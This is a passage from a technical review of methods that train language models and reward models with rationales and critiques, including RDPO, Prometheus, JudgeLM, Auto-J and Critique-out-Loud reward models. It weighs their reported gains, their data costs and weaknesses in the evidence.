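The conditions are also hard to reconcile with useful rationales. If the policy's probabilities were accurate, the 40-token rationale above would have an entropy of about 40 bits given the pair, and at least as much given only the label, so the limit η₁ could not be small. A rationale that only repeats the label makes η₁ zero, but it adds no information about the pair. The two bounds then also take the same form, and any advantage depends only on the assumption that δ is small. Just and colleagues acknowledge that they justify this assumption only partially and that a full justification would depend on the training algorithm.

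The larger problem is that the theorem covers a model that reads a rationale and predicts the label, whereas RDPO gives the policy the label and trains it to write the rationale. When the policy later answers a user, it has neither. ReCouPLe, which Hwang and colleagues present in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, is closer to the theorem. Their reward model uses a stated reason, such as "avoids collisions", as a direction along which to compare two behaviours, and can reuse that direction in new tasks. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when conditions change. This result supports using reasons in a reward model but does not show that training a policy to write reasons improves it.

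Just and colleagues found that policies learned faster from general rationales than from detailed ones and that shuffled rationales did harm, and they see both results as support for the theory. Both results fit the theory, but neither tests it strongly. General rationales repeat a few themes, such as clarity and concision, which would make them easier to learn under almost any theory, and training on irrelevant text would be expected to do harm.

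### Later losses that use reasons

RDPO imitates every rationale it receives, including the false ones about the kidneys. Later methods often compare a better rationale with a worse one. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) does this for reasons that support an answer rather than a preference. A model produces several lines of reasoning that reach the correct answer, identifies the points they share, and rewrites them as one compact rationale. DPO then treats the rewrite as preferred and the originals as rejected. As in RDPO, the model has the conclusion available when it writes the reasons, but here the loss also uses a rejected text and a frozen copy of the model. Agreement between several lines of reasoning partly protects against invented reasons, though they may all share a mistake.

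RDPO also does not ensure that the policy acts on the reasons it writes. For example, a policy could learn to praise concision while still writing long-winded responses. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes a loss that connects explanations to decisions. The model makes a decision and writes five explanations of it. An attribution method then estimates how much each part of the input influenced the decision and each explanation, and the parts are ranked by influence. The explanation whose ranking best matches the decision's becomes the preferred one, and the explanation whose ranking matches worst becomes the rejected one. This training can make an explanation more faithful to a decision without improving the decision.

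*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests rationales more directly. Its model explains why a reward model scored one response above another, and counterfactual experiments check whether the reward model's scores behave as the explanation implies. DPO then trains the explainer to favour explanations that pass. The explainer is separate from the policy that answers users, which this training leaves unchanged.

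Other methods make the reasons part of the response. In *POVQA* (2025), which covers video question answering, each preferred or rejected response contains a rationale and an answer, so the ordinary DPO loss applies to both. Users therefore see reasons as well as answers. DPO is optional in this method because training on small preference sets can be unstable or can improve one measure at the expense of another.

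*ExPO* (2025) applies a similar approach to hard reasoning problems. The model sees the correct answer and explains how to reach it, and this explanation becomes the preferred response. The same model writes the rejected response without seeing the answer. Using expert-written solutions as the preferred responses instead produced a deceptively low training loss but weak results, because the model assigned the expert text much lower probability than its own writing. Generating new explanations as the policy changed worked better. This may be a reason to prefer rationales from the policy itself, and Just and colleagues got slightly better results when the same model served as both policy and rationale writer. But RDPO never compares a rationale with a rejected one, so the failure with expert text may not carry over to human justifications.

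A policy can also read reasons instead of writing them. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a policy that learns to produce a response given a prompt and a piece of written feedback. Bayes' rule shows how this relates to RDPO:

P(response | prompt, feedback) ∝ P(response | prompt) · P(feedback | prompt, response).

RDPO's rationale term resembles the last factor because it predicts comments from responses. The feedback-conditional policy learns the left side directly, first from a fixed dataset and then online. Given a new prompt, it can generate an answer conditioned on favourable feedback, so the feedback text influences the answer more directly than in RDPO.

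The extra information need not be verbal. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2025), Zhang and colleagues relabel preference pairs with quality scores and train the policy to take account of them. They report consistent and considerable improvements over DPO. RDPO's gains over DPO could likewise come partly from having more information about each pair, whether or not that information consists of reasons. Comparing rationales with scores on the same pairs would help separate the effect of reasons from the effect of extra information.

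*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that training on rationales sometimes makes language models perform worse. By contrast, *Rationalize and Align* (2025) reports that a writing assistant trained on automatically generated rationales and preference pairs beat GPT-4o by an average of 7.1 points across eight sets of writing tests. The assistant also used a different model and a new preference method, so the comparison provides little evidence of what the rationales contributed. Some similarly named methods do not use reasons for preferences. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a "rationale" is a worked solution, part of which the model sees when it retries a problem.

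*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) describes the most recent approach, PrefMind, a system for tasks that combine text with other media such as images. The policy, called the generator, and a critic each judge which response is better, then discuss and revise their judgments. The system checks their verdicts against human labels and improves the response only if the generator's verdict and the critic's revised verdict are both correct. Failed cases still train their judgment. Unlike RDPO's fixed rationales, these discussions change as the policy learns, and neither model can simply justify a label it has been given. But, as in outcome-only training, the system uses human labels to check only the verdicts, not the reasons for them.

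## Do rationales reduce the number of comparisons needed?

Just and colleagues report that RDPO can match the quality of DPO with up to three times fewer preference pairs. Research on reward models has put the value of one critiqued pair at 40 plain ones. Both figures come from comparing learning curves, and neither includes the cost of the extra text.

### The RDPO learning curves

In the main experiments, Just and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They took 12,000 training pairs and 512 test prompts from both Orca and UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned the model on preferred responses to get a baseline, then trained it further with DPO or RDPO on between 1,000 and 12,000 pairs. GPT-4o judged each policy's answers against the baseline's in shuffled order, and the win rates are averages over three rounds of judging.

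On Orca, DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs. RDPO reached 60% with 3,000 pairs and eventually exceeded 66%. The share of draws stayed low and stable, so RDPO gained by turning losses into wins.

Results on UltraFeedback were similar, except that DPO got worse as the number of pairs grew. Just and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to DPO exploiting length, since preferred responses in UltraFeedback tend to be longer. Part of RDPO's advantage on this dataset comes from DPO's decline, which makes the advantage harder to express as a number of pairs saved.

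In direct comparisons, RDPO policies trained on only 1,000 pairs won more often than they lost against DPO policies trained on 11,000 Orca pairs or 12,000 UltraFeedback pairs. With more pairs, the RDPO policies won over 60% of comparisons. By this measure, rationales reduced the number of pairs needed more than tenfold.

The judge's instructions probably favoured RDPO. The judge was asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", and the general rationales often praise concision. A policy can learn to write shorter answers from relatively few examples, so some of the early gain may come from brevity. RDPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that can correct for length. This result supports a gain in quality, but Just and colleagues report no learning curve for that test, so it does not show how many fewer pairs RDPO needs.

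### Which rationales help?

Policies learned faster from general rationales than from detailed ones, but both kinds reduced the number of pairs needed. Policies trained on 3,000 pairs with either kind won more than 57% of comparisons against the DPO policy trained on 11,000 pairs.

The starting model made more difference. On Orca, with the rationale weight γ varied from 1 to 10, the win rates against DPO were:

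| Starting model | General rationales | Detailed rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60–63% | 60–66% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 55–62% | 56–60% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 55–58% | 48–51% |

Detailed rationales gave Zephyr no advantage. Just and colleagues suggest that this model needs better rationales. Another possible reason is that Zephyr had less to learn from the rationales because its developers had already trained it with DPO.

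Rationales also transferred between models. Those written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct or the smaller Phi-3-Mini helped Mistral nearly as much as its own.

Two further experiments used deliberately bad rationales. In one, the policy trained on shuffled detailed rationales lost 99% of its comparisons with a policy trained on the originals and won fewer than 1%. In the other, Just and colleagues negated the general rationales, and the resulting policy lost by 87% to 10%.

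These results show that training on bad rationales does harm. The fine-tuned baseline, which had no preference training, still won some comparisons with RDPO, so a policy that loses 99% of them has probably been damaged by its training. The results are much weaker evidence that good rationales help, because Just and colleagues compared the bad rationales only with good ones, not with plain DPO. A more informative control would be harmless text that gives no reasons, such as a sentence restating which response won. If training with that text also beat plain DPO, the reasons would not explain the improvement.

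### Were the computing costs equal?

Just and colleagues acknowledge that rationales can increase computing time, but argue that this is offset because the policy needs fewer preference pairs to converge. They report no comparison in which training with and without rationales processes the same number of tokens.

For each pair, DPO runs the policy over two texts, each containing the prompt and one response. RDPO adds a third text containing the prompt, both responses and the rationale. The two responses in an Orca pair total about 1,760 characters on average, so the third text is roughly as long as the other two together. By this rough estimate, training on 3,000 pairs with RDPO would take about as much computation as training on 6,000 with DPO. The threefold reduction in pairs would then be only about a 1.5-fold reduction in computation, not counting the time needed to generate the rationales.

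DPO could also have used the additional computation to go through its 3,000 pairs twice. Just and colleagues tried extra passes only for RDPO, so it is unknown whether they would have helped DPO. They didn't help RDPO, whose win rate against DPO when trained with general rationales was 76% after one pass, 75% after two and 74% after three.

RDPO may learn faster per pair partly because it trains for longer on each one. The extra training time hardly matters to a developer who pays people to label pairs, since training on 12,000 pairs took only two to three hours of GPU time.

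### Critiques for reward models

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) train a scalar reward model to score each response from the prompt, the response and a short critique of that response. A language model writes the critique without access to the label or the other response. The reward model trains on the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with a larger margin for pairs that the annotator found easier to separate.

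Unlike RDPO, this method also needs the text after training. Before the reward model scores a new response, the same language model must write a critique of it, so every score depends partly on the stronger model's critique.

The training set had 5,000 conversations, each labelled by one person. Ye and colleagues tried six critique writers and three base models for the reward model. The table gives results for five of the writers as simple averages over the four categories of RewardBench. The last column gives the number of pairs without critiques needed to match 5,000 pairs with critiques, measured on the Command 35B base model.

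| Critique writer | LLaMA2-7B base | Command 35B base | Command R | Equivalent plain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 | – |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 | not reported |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 | about 62,000 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 | about 62,000 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 | about 90,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 | over 200,000 |

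Ye and colleagues estimate that a high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 plain pairs, based on dividing 200,000 plain pairs by 5,000 critiqued pairs. That rate applies only to critiques written by GPT-4 Turbo. The rate is 18 for Command R+ and about 12 for the two critique writers below it. Each critiqued pair also contains two critiques, one per response, so GPT-4 Turbo's rate is closer to 20 plain pairs per critique.

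The rate also depends on the starting model. Command R is the Command 35B base model after further tuning, some of it on preference data. Critiques from five of the six writers lowered its scores, and GPT-4 Turbo's raised them by less than a point. Even without critiques, Command R scored higher than the base model did with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. Most developers start from a model that has already had some tuning, so their results will probably be closer to Command R's.

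The advantage of adding critiques also shrank with more data. With critiques from Command R+, it was largest between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs and had nearly disappeared by 200,000, although it lasted longer on difficult categories such as reasoning.

Reward models with equal average accuracy can differ widely within categories. On ordinary chat questions, the reward model with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques chose the better response 38% of the time, well below chance. Accuracy on these questions rose to about 91% with more training pairs. Replacing 200,000 plain pairs with 5,000 critiqued ones would therefore produce a reward model with a good average that usually picks the worse of two chat replies.

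The reward model may also be mostly reproducing the stronger model's judgments. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score the responses itself, from 0 to 10. It got only 7% correct on reasoning, mainly because it gave both responses the same score and ties counted as errors. Asking it which response was better would have been a fairer test. They report no such test for GPT-4 Turbo, whose critiques produced the rate of 40.

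They also mention an early trial in which a small number of human critiques gave slightly higher accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo's, but give neither the trial's size nor its cost. They did not train any policies with these reward models, so the effect on a policy's answers is unknown.

### Larger datasets and prices

Just and colleagues tested at most 12,000 pairs and models of up to eight billion parameters. Newer studies use larger datasets but address a different question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, vary the number of human critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels, so they measure what critiques add to labels, not how many labels they replace. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, consider human critiques hard to collect in quantity and train a model to extend their use to pairs that have only labels.

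Whether a rationale is worth buying depends on its price relative to a label. Suppose a label costs c and a rationale costs r, and rationales reduce the number of pairs needed by a factor of k. Buying them saves money if c + r is less than kc, or equivalently if

r < (k − 1) c.

If k is 3, a rationale can cost as much as two labels before the saving disappears.

Estimates of c vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project in which trained annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.67 for a human label and gives $0.0011 for one from GPT-4o. If RDPO's threefold saving held for human labels at $0.67 each, a rationale could cost up to $1.34 without raising the total cost. A model can write one for a fraction of a cent, so model-written rationales would clearly be worth the cost.

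But the saving has not been tested on human labels. The labels in UltraFeedback, for example, came from a language model. If GPT-4o supplies the labels, a rationale can cost no more than $0.0022 before it cancels the saving. *Balancing the Budget* puts the cost of having GPT-4o write a complete training example at $0.0023, so a rationale of similar length would save nothing. A small model like Mistral would write it for less, but GPT-4o labels cost so little that there is hardly any reason to reduce their number.

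Human rationales are harder to justify on cost. At the pay rates in *ER-Test*, an explanation added 40% to the price of a label, so explanations would pay for themselves only if k were above 1.4. A HelpSteer2 justification would probably add more than 40%, since typing one takes over two minutes. There is also little evidence that k is above 1 for human text, given that training on HelpSteer2 justifications slightly lowered a reward model's overall score.

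A proper test would fix the budget and let the number of pairs vary. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) do this in *Human or Synthetic?* for human and synthetic preference data, but not for rationales. They price a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair for general helpfulness at about one cent, including the generated conversation. They train three models of seven to eight billion parameters at each budget, with two runs per setting.

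Synthetic data came close to its best results within a few hundred dollars. At an estimated $1.30 per pair, the same money bought between 76 and 769 human pairs from HelpSteer3, and training on them barely improved the models. With 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. The price estimate is based on an earlier crowdsourcing project and covers only the annotators' labour. HelpSteer3's annotators also wrote justifications, so its real cost per pair was probably higher.

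The same design would work for rationales. If a written reason added 40% to the price, $13,000 would buy either 10,000 plain pairs or about 7,100 pairs with reasons. Neither Banerjee and colleagues nor any of the rationale studies described above make this comparison.

The money for rationales could also go towards better pairs. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project added 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial dataset and got almost no improvement, whereas curated pairs produced steady gains. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that the quality of the preferred responses plays a dominant role in DPO. A rationale doesn't change those responses, so a developer might do better to pay for improved responses than for explanations of mediocre ones.

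### Where the factor of three comes from

The threefold reduction comes from the Orca curves for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where DPO reaches a 60% win rate at 9,000 pairs and RDPO reaches it at 3,000. The DPO curve is almost flat near 9,000 pairs, so a small error in the win rate can shift the point where it reaches 60% by thousands of pairs. With 512 test prompts, a 60% win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. If DPO had reached 60% at 6,000 pairs, the reduction would have been twofold.

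Results also vary between training runs. Just and colleagues report error bars of less than three points for their win rates but describe no repeated training runs. In their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct with general rationales, the win rate against DPO rises from 55% to 62% and then falls to 57% as γ increases from 1 to 1.5 to 2. Such small changes in γ are unlikely to have such large and opposite effects, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

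Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) did repeat their runs in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*. They trained another Mistral-based model with plain DPO on increasing shares of a dataset that combined Orca, UltraFeedback and a third collection. One of the three runs differed markedly from the other two, and the average improvement dipped at 60% of the data before recovering. Performance also dipped at intermediate sizes when they used Orca alone, with at most 10,320 pairs. A single DPO curve on this kind of data is therefore a weak basis for an exact ratio.

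The count of 3,000 pairs may also leave out some of the data. Just and colleagues do not say how many preferred responses they used to fine-tune the baseline. If they used all 12,000, the policy had already been trained to imitate the preferred response in every pair before RDPO began. DPO had the same advantage, so the comparison between the methods would still be fair, but the policy would have needed more data than the 3,000 pairs.

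RDPO's advantage over DPO is better supported than the exact ratio, since it appears on both datasets and with several starting models. But selecting comparisons carefully can reduce the number needed by a similar amount. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) select pairs using separate judgments on different aspects of the responses, and training on 30% of the dataset outperforms training on all of it. Just and colleagues do not compare rationales with this kind of selection, so it is unclear whether the two reductions would add up or whether rationales would add little to a well-chosen 30%.

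## How are open evaluator models taught to write feedback before a verdict?

The reward models that Ye and colleagues trained depended on another model for their critiques, but an evaluator can learn to write its own. Since 2023, several research groups have trained open models, whose weights anyone can download, to imitate judgments written by a stronger proprietary model, usually GPT-4. They did this partly to save money. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prometheus* that using GPT-4 to grade models of four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. The groups also wanted control, since OpenAI could change GPT-4 between experiments.

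### How GPT-4 wrote the data for Prometheus

Prometheus reads an instruction, a response, a scoring rubric and a reference answer. The rubric names a criterion and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5, and the reference answer would earn a 5. The model then writes a critique, which Kim and colleagues call feedback, followed by a fixed marker and a score. In one example, the instruction is to explain photosynthesis to a middle school student, and the criterion is whether a non-expert could understand the explanation. Prometheus writes that the response uses terms like "chloroplasts" without explaining them, and gives it a 3.

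GPT-4 produced nearly all the training data, in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4 read four of these at a time, invented new ones and paraphrased them, which brought the total to 1,000.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, each with a reference answer.
4. For each of the 20,000 instructions, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for each score, and feedback on each response.

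In the last step, the researchers gave GPT-4 a score and asked it to write a response that would earn that score, then feedback explaining why. As in RDPO, the model writing the reasons was given the label. This method produced exactly 20,000 examples of each score. The researchers also told GPT-4 to give each response as many sentences as the reference answer, so that longer responses would not get higher scores in the training data.

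The drawback is that a response written to earn a 2 may deserve a 3. When GPT-4 graded such responses afresh, its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the intended ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with each other when it graded the same responses repeatedly on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat prompts. The intended scores therefore differ from GPT-4's by more than GPT-4's scores usually vary between gradings.

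Kim and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama-2-Chat on this data. On rubrics not seen in training, scores from the 13-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.86 with the intended scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4, probably because the model had learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes when prompted to produce a mediocre answer. On Vicuna Bench, where other models wrote the responses, its correlation with GPT-4's scores was only 0.47.

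### Removing the rubric, the reference or the feedback

Kim and colleagues tested what each component contributes by training versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that each lacked one component. The first results column shows the correlation with the intended scores on new rubrics, and the second shows the correlation with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench.

| Version | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
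|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat before training | 0.463 | 0.175 |
| Prometheus | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| Without feedback (score only) | 0.673 | 0.413 |

Removing the reference answer hurt performance most on both tests. With a reference, the evaluator can compare two texts instead of working out the answer itself. But a judge model may fail to use a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced the correct reference with a different one. Every judge model became much less accurate, and judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given.

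Removing the feedback lowered performance by 0.17 on the new rubrics but only 0.04 on Vicuna Bench. Vicuna Bench has just 80 prompts, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Training on scores alone accounted for over 80% of the improvement on Vicuna Bench and just over half of the improvement on the new rubrics. Feedback may have helped more on the new rubrics because GPT-4 wrote each training response and its feedback together, so the feedback describes flaws that GPT-4 had put there on purpose. Learning to describe such flaws would help most on responses made the same way.

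### Prometheus 2: grading and comparing

Prometheus grades one response at a time, so two responses being compared may get the same score. Kim and colleagues broke these ties by sampling new scores until they differed. They tested the model on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs that people labelled for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The 13-billion-parameter model picked the preferred response 79% of the time, compared with 74% before training.

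In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained models both to score single responses and to compare pairs. They formed all ten possible pairs from the five responses to each instruction in the original dataset, which gave 200,000 comparisons. They used the existing scores to determine which response in each pair was better, then had GPT-4 write new feedback on what the two responses had in common and how they differed.

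Training one model on both kinds of data worked poorly. It often did worse than a model trained on only one kind. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same starting model, one on grades and one on comparisons, and combined their weights. In the simplest version, each weight in the final model is

θ = α θ_grade + (1 − α) θ_compare,

where α sets the share of the grading model. The released models use a variant that first discards a random part of what each copy learned. With Mixtral-8x7B as the starting model, the average correlation with GPT-4's grades was 0.595 after joint training, 0.625 after training on grades alone and 0.670 after merging. Accuracy on comparisons was about 75% with either joint training or comparisons alone, and 79% after merging.

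Kim and colleagues tested whether merging helped only because averaging two models can cancel some of their errors. They merged pairs of models trained on the same kind of data with different random seeds. These merged models were slightly worse than single ones, so the benefit came from combining the two tasks, though Kim and colleagues do not fully explain why.

The table compares the larger Prometheus 2 with its starting model and with GPT-4. FLASK is a set of 200 prompts whose responses people also graded. The comparisons exclude ties.

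| Test | Mixtral before training | Prometheus 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK, correlation with people | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.679 |
| FLASK, correlation with GPT-4 | 0.483 | 0.659 | – |
| Vicuna Bench, correlation with GPT-4 | 0.566 | 0.685 | – |
| MT Bench, correlation with GPT-4 | 0.551 | 0.665 | – |
| HHH Alignment, agreement with people | 77.4% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| MT Bench comparisons, agreement with people | 71.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% |
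| Auto-J Eval, agreement with people | 73.5% | 80.0% | 83.1% |

The first Prometheus had reached a correlation of 0.449 with human ratings on FLASK, so its successor closed almost half of the gap to GPT-4. The gains on comparisons are uneven. Training on 300,000 examples added half a point on MT Bench. PairRM scored 84.6% on HHH Alignment with only 0.4 billion parameters and no written feedback, though this ranking model had trained on similar data.

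### Should the reason come before or after the score?

Other early evaluators put the verdict first. *PandaLM* (2023) describes a model that outputs which response is better, then a brief reason, then its own reference response. GPT-3.5 supplied the training judgments, and the researchers removed those that changed when the two responses swapped places. A reason written after the verdict cannot influence it, so training on such reasons could help only indirectly, as in RDPO.

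*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used the same order, with GPT-4 as the teacher and 100,000 training examples. Its models score each answer and then, if asked, explain the scores. The main advantage is speed, since the judge can stop after scoring. On eight GPUs, the smallest model judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes without reasons and 50 minutes with them.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that explains first, using 3,500 examples for each order. Agreement with GPT-4 was 75.9% with the score first and 75.5% with the explanation first. They report that explaining first reduces position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When the answers swapped places, the score-first judge changed its verdict in 26.6% of pairs and the explanation-first judge in 25.6%, which is hardly better. In those pairs, the score-first judge usually favoured whichever answer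 came first, while the explanation-first judge favoured the two positions more equally.

The order made a clear difference in the narrower task of essay grading. *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models graded best when they gave the score first, and notably worse when they wrote feedback or examples of errors beforehand. The researchers suggest that an early score helps the model choose feedback to match. If so, the feedback justifies a grade the model has already given.

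Auto-J, an evaluator with 13 billion parameters, gives its reasons before its verdict. To train it, Li, Sun and colleagues (*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, 2024) divided requests into 58 types, such as planning or writing an email, and wrote criteria for each. GPT-4 used the criteria to compare pairs of responses that people had already labelled, and the researchers kept a judgment only if its verdict matched the human label. This left 3,436 comparisons, to which they added 960 critiques of single responses. They removed the criteria from the training inputs because models given the criteria tended to paraphrase them instead of judging the response.

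Li and colleagues also trained a model on the same comparisons to output only the decision. It agreed with people on 55.0% of 1,392 test pairs, compared with 54.8% for Auto-J and 54.5% for a scalar reward model trained on the same comparisons. These percentages look low because the test includes ties and counts a verdict only if it stays the same when the two responses are swapped. With this many pairs, the standard error is over one percentage point, so the three results are indistinguishable.

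The Auto-J experiment is a better test of feedback than the Prometheus ablation because people supplied the labels and the responses were not written to earn a particular score. Training on feedback made no measurable difference to Auto-J's accuracy, and training on the human justifications in HelpSteer2 slightly lowered accuracy. The large benefit in the Prometheus experiments appears only on responses that GPT-4 wrote together with the feedback. But Auto-J had few training examples and started from a 2023 model, so later models may make better use of critiques.

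### Open evaluators in 2025 and 2026

Prometheus, PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J are now mainly of historical interest. Newer evaluators start from stronger models, and many add reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. Evaluators trained only by imitation are still common, but researchers now pay more attention to how the critiques are organised.

RubricRM, from *OpenRubrics* (2025), uses one model to write a rubric for the request and another to judge the responses by it. Under the prompt used to generate its training judgments, the judge first identifies the most important objective rule, such as a word limit. It then checks both responses against every criterion, cites evidence and sums up.

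In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Mix-GRM, a reward model that learns two kinds of critique. For questions of taste, they sampled several critiques of the same pair and merged their points into one broad critique. For questions with a right answer, a model first solved the problem and then judged the responses using that solution. They compared Mix-GRM with other reward models on five benchmarks. The average below also includes RewardBench and RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness.

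| Evaluator | Training examples | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | 2.5 million | 73.4 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 75.9 |
| RubricRM-8B | 36,000 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 62.5 | 74.7 |
| Mix-GRM, imitation only | 9,000 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 62.1 | 75.1 |
| Mix-GRM, after reinforcement learning | 9,000 + 21,000 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 64.8 | 79.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (scalar) | 44,000 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
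| Gemini-3-Flash (proprietary) | – | 91.1 | 93.8 | 76.4 | 87.2 |

The three evaluators trained without reinforcement learning score within about a point of each other, although FARE-8B was trained on nearly 280 times as many examples as Mix-GRM. None of them beats the scalar model on average, but all three beat it on RM-Bench, where style can mislead a judge. The proprietary model, which only followed a prompt, scores far higher than all of them.

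Changing the critiques changed the verdicts even when the number of training examples stayed the same. A model trained on ordinary critiques scored 68.2% on questions of taste and 72.2% on questions of correctness. Training only on broad critiques gave scores of 69.3% and 70.2%, training only on critiques that begin with a solution gave 65.9% and 72.8%, and training on the mixture gave 70.0% and 73.5%. The content of a critique therefore affects accuracy, and a critique poorly matched to the question can lower accuracy more than a well-matched one raises it.

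*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) returns to giving the score first. It writes a rubric for each answer, and for each criterion gives a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested edit and a revised answer. GPT-5 wrote the 1.18 million training examples for the scoring model, and the researchers kept only those on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score. The best version reached a correlation of 0.956 with the scores in the test set, compared with 0.921 for GPT-5. But the test scores were also filtered GPT-5 scores, so, as with Prometheus, the trained model predicted its teacher's labels better than the teacher did. Another GPT-5 model judged that 73% of the revised answers were improvements, so that result also depends on what GPT-5 prefers.

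### Does the evaluator inherit its teacher's tastes?

An evaluator trained to imitate GPT-4 may learn GPT-4's preferences and style of justification instead of what makes a response good. This can easily happen with the Prometheus data, because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that count as perfect, and its prompt asked for them to be as detailed as possible unless the rubric was about brevity. These preferences can also spread to other evaluators. *FeedEval* (2026) describes a system for judging feedback on student essays, and one of its components was trained on the Prometheus dataset to recognize valid feedback.

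Auto-J's critiques similarly call for detail. Li and colleagues present one as a good example. It assesses a short answer about grilling salmon, which recommends medium-high heat, with five to seven minutes on one side and three to four on the other. The critique says the answer lacks specific cooking times, but then quotes the times the answer gives. It also says the answer should have cited credible sources and asked about the user's grill, and gives it 5 out of 10.

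Tests against human judgments are the main reply to this objection. On FLASK, training raised the larger Prometheus 2 model's correlation with GPT-4 by 0.18 and its correlation with human judgments by 0.14. For the smaller model, both correlations rose by 0.17. If training had mainly taught the models GPT-4's peculiarities, agreement with GPT-4 should have risen much more than agreement with people.

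A student model can agree with people more often than its teacher does. On PandaLM's human-labelled test set, the largest JudgeLM model agreed with the labels on 75.2% of pairs, while its teacher, GPT-4, agreed on 66.5%. Zhu and colleagues took GPT-4's figure from the earlier PandaLM work, so a different prompt may explain part of the gap. But their model was also more consistent than GPT-4 when the two answers swapped places. They had trained it on each pair in both orders, which discourages it from copying GPT-4's position bias.

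These results measure scores and choices more than the quality of the reasons. When Kim and colleagues asked people to compare feedback, the raters preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 59% of the time. They mostly rejected GPT-4's feedback for being too general and Prometheus's for being too critical. Prometheus's scores also correlated slightly better with human scores than GPT-4's did (0.897 against 0.882), but this test excluded mathematics and code and had only 45 items, so the margin of error is several times the difference.

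People may also prefer feedback that is specific but wrong. In one item, a pole's shadow falls to a man's right shortly after sunrise, and the task is to work out which way he is facing. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. The graded response answers east. GPT-4's feedback correctly gives the answer as south, while Prometheus's gives it as west and criticises the response at greater length. The annotators rejected GPT-4's feedback as too abstract.

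Rewarding feedback directly can make people like it more. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) compares an essay grader rewarded only for its scores with one rewarded for both its scores and its feedback. People preferred the second grader's feedback, even though it was slightly shorter. Developers can also rely less on the teacher's verdicts. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes a judge trained without any GPT-4 scores, and Auto-J's training data excludes GPT-4 judgments that contradict human labels. That filter still lets through judgments that reach the right verdict for poor reasons.

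## Does writing a critique first make a reward model more accurate?

Several groups have trained a scalar model and a critique-writing model on the same preference pairs. The critique-writing model is usually more accurate, typically by a few percentage points and occasionally by far more, but on some tests it does no better or does worse. Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the critique, because the two models often also differ in training method, help from stronger models, or computation per verdict. Most of the critique-writing models learn at least partly from critiques they write themselves, whereas Auto-J and Prometheus learned only from GPT-4's.

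### A critique followed by a score

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, give a scalar reward model back the ability to write. The model reads a prompt and one response, writes a critique, and then computes a score from all three texts. Training has three steps:

1. A stronger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes a critique of every response, and the reward model learns to imitate these critiques.
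2. The reward model writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the stronger model's.
3. The reward model learns to score responses with its own critiques in view.

For a pair in which A is the preferred response, the loss in the last step is

loss = −log σ( r(A, c_A) − r(B, c_B) ) + λ · (imitation loss on the critiques),

where c_A and c_B are the critiques of the two responses. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second keeps the model from losing its ability to write critiques.

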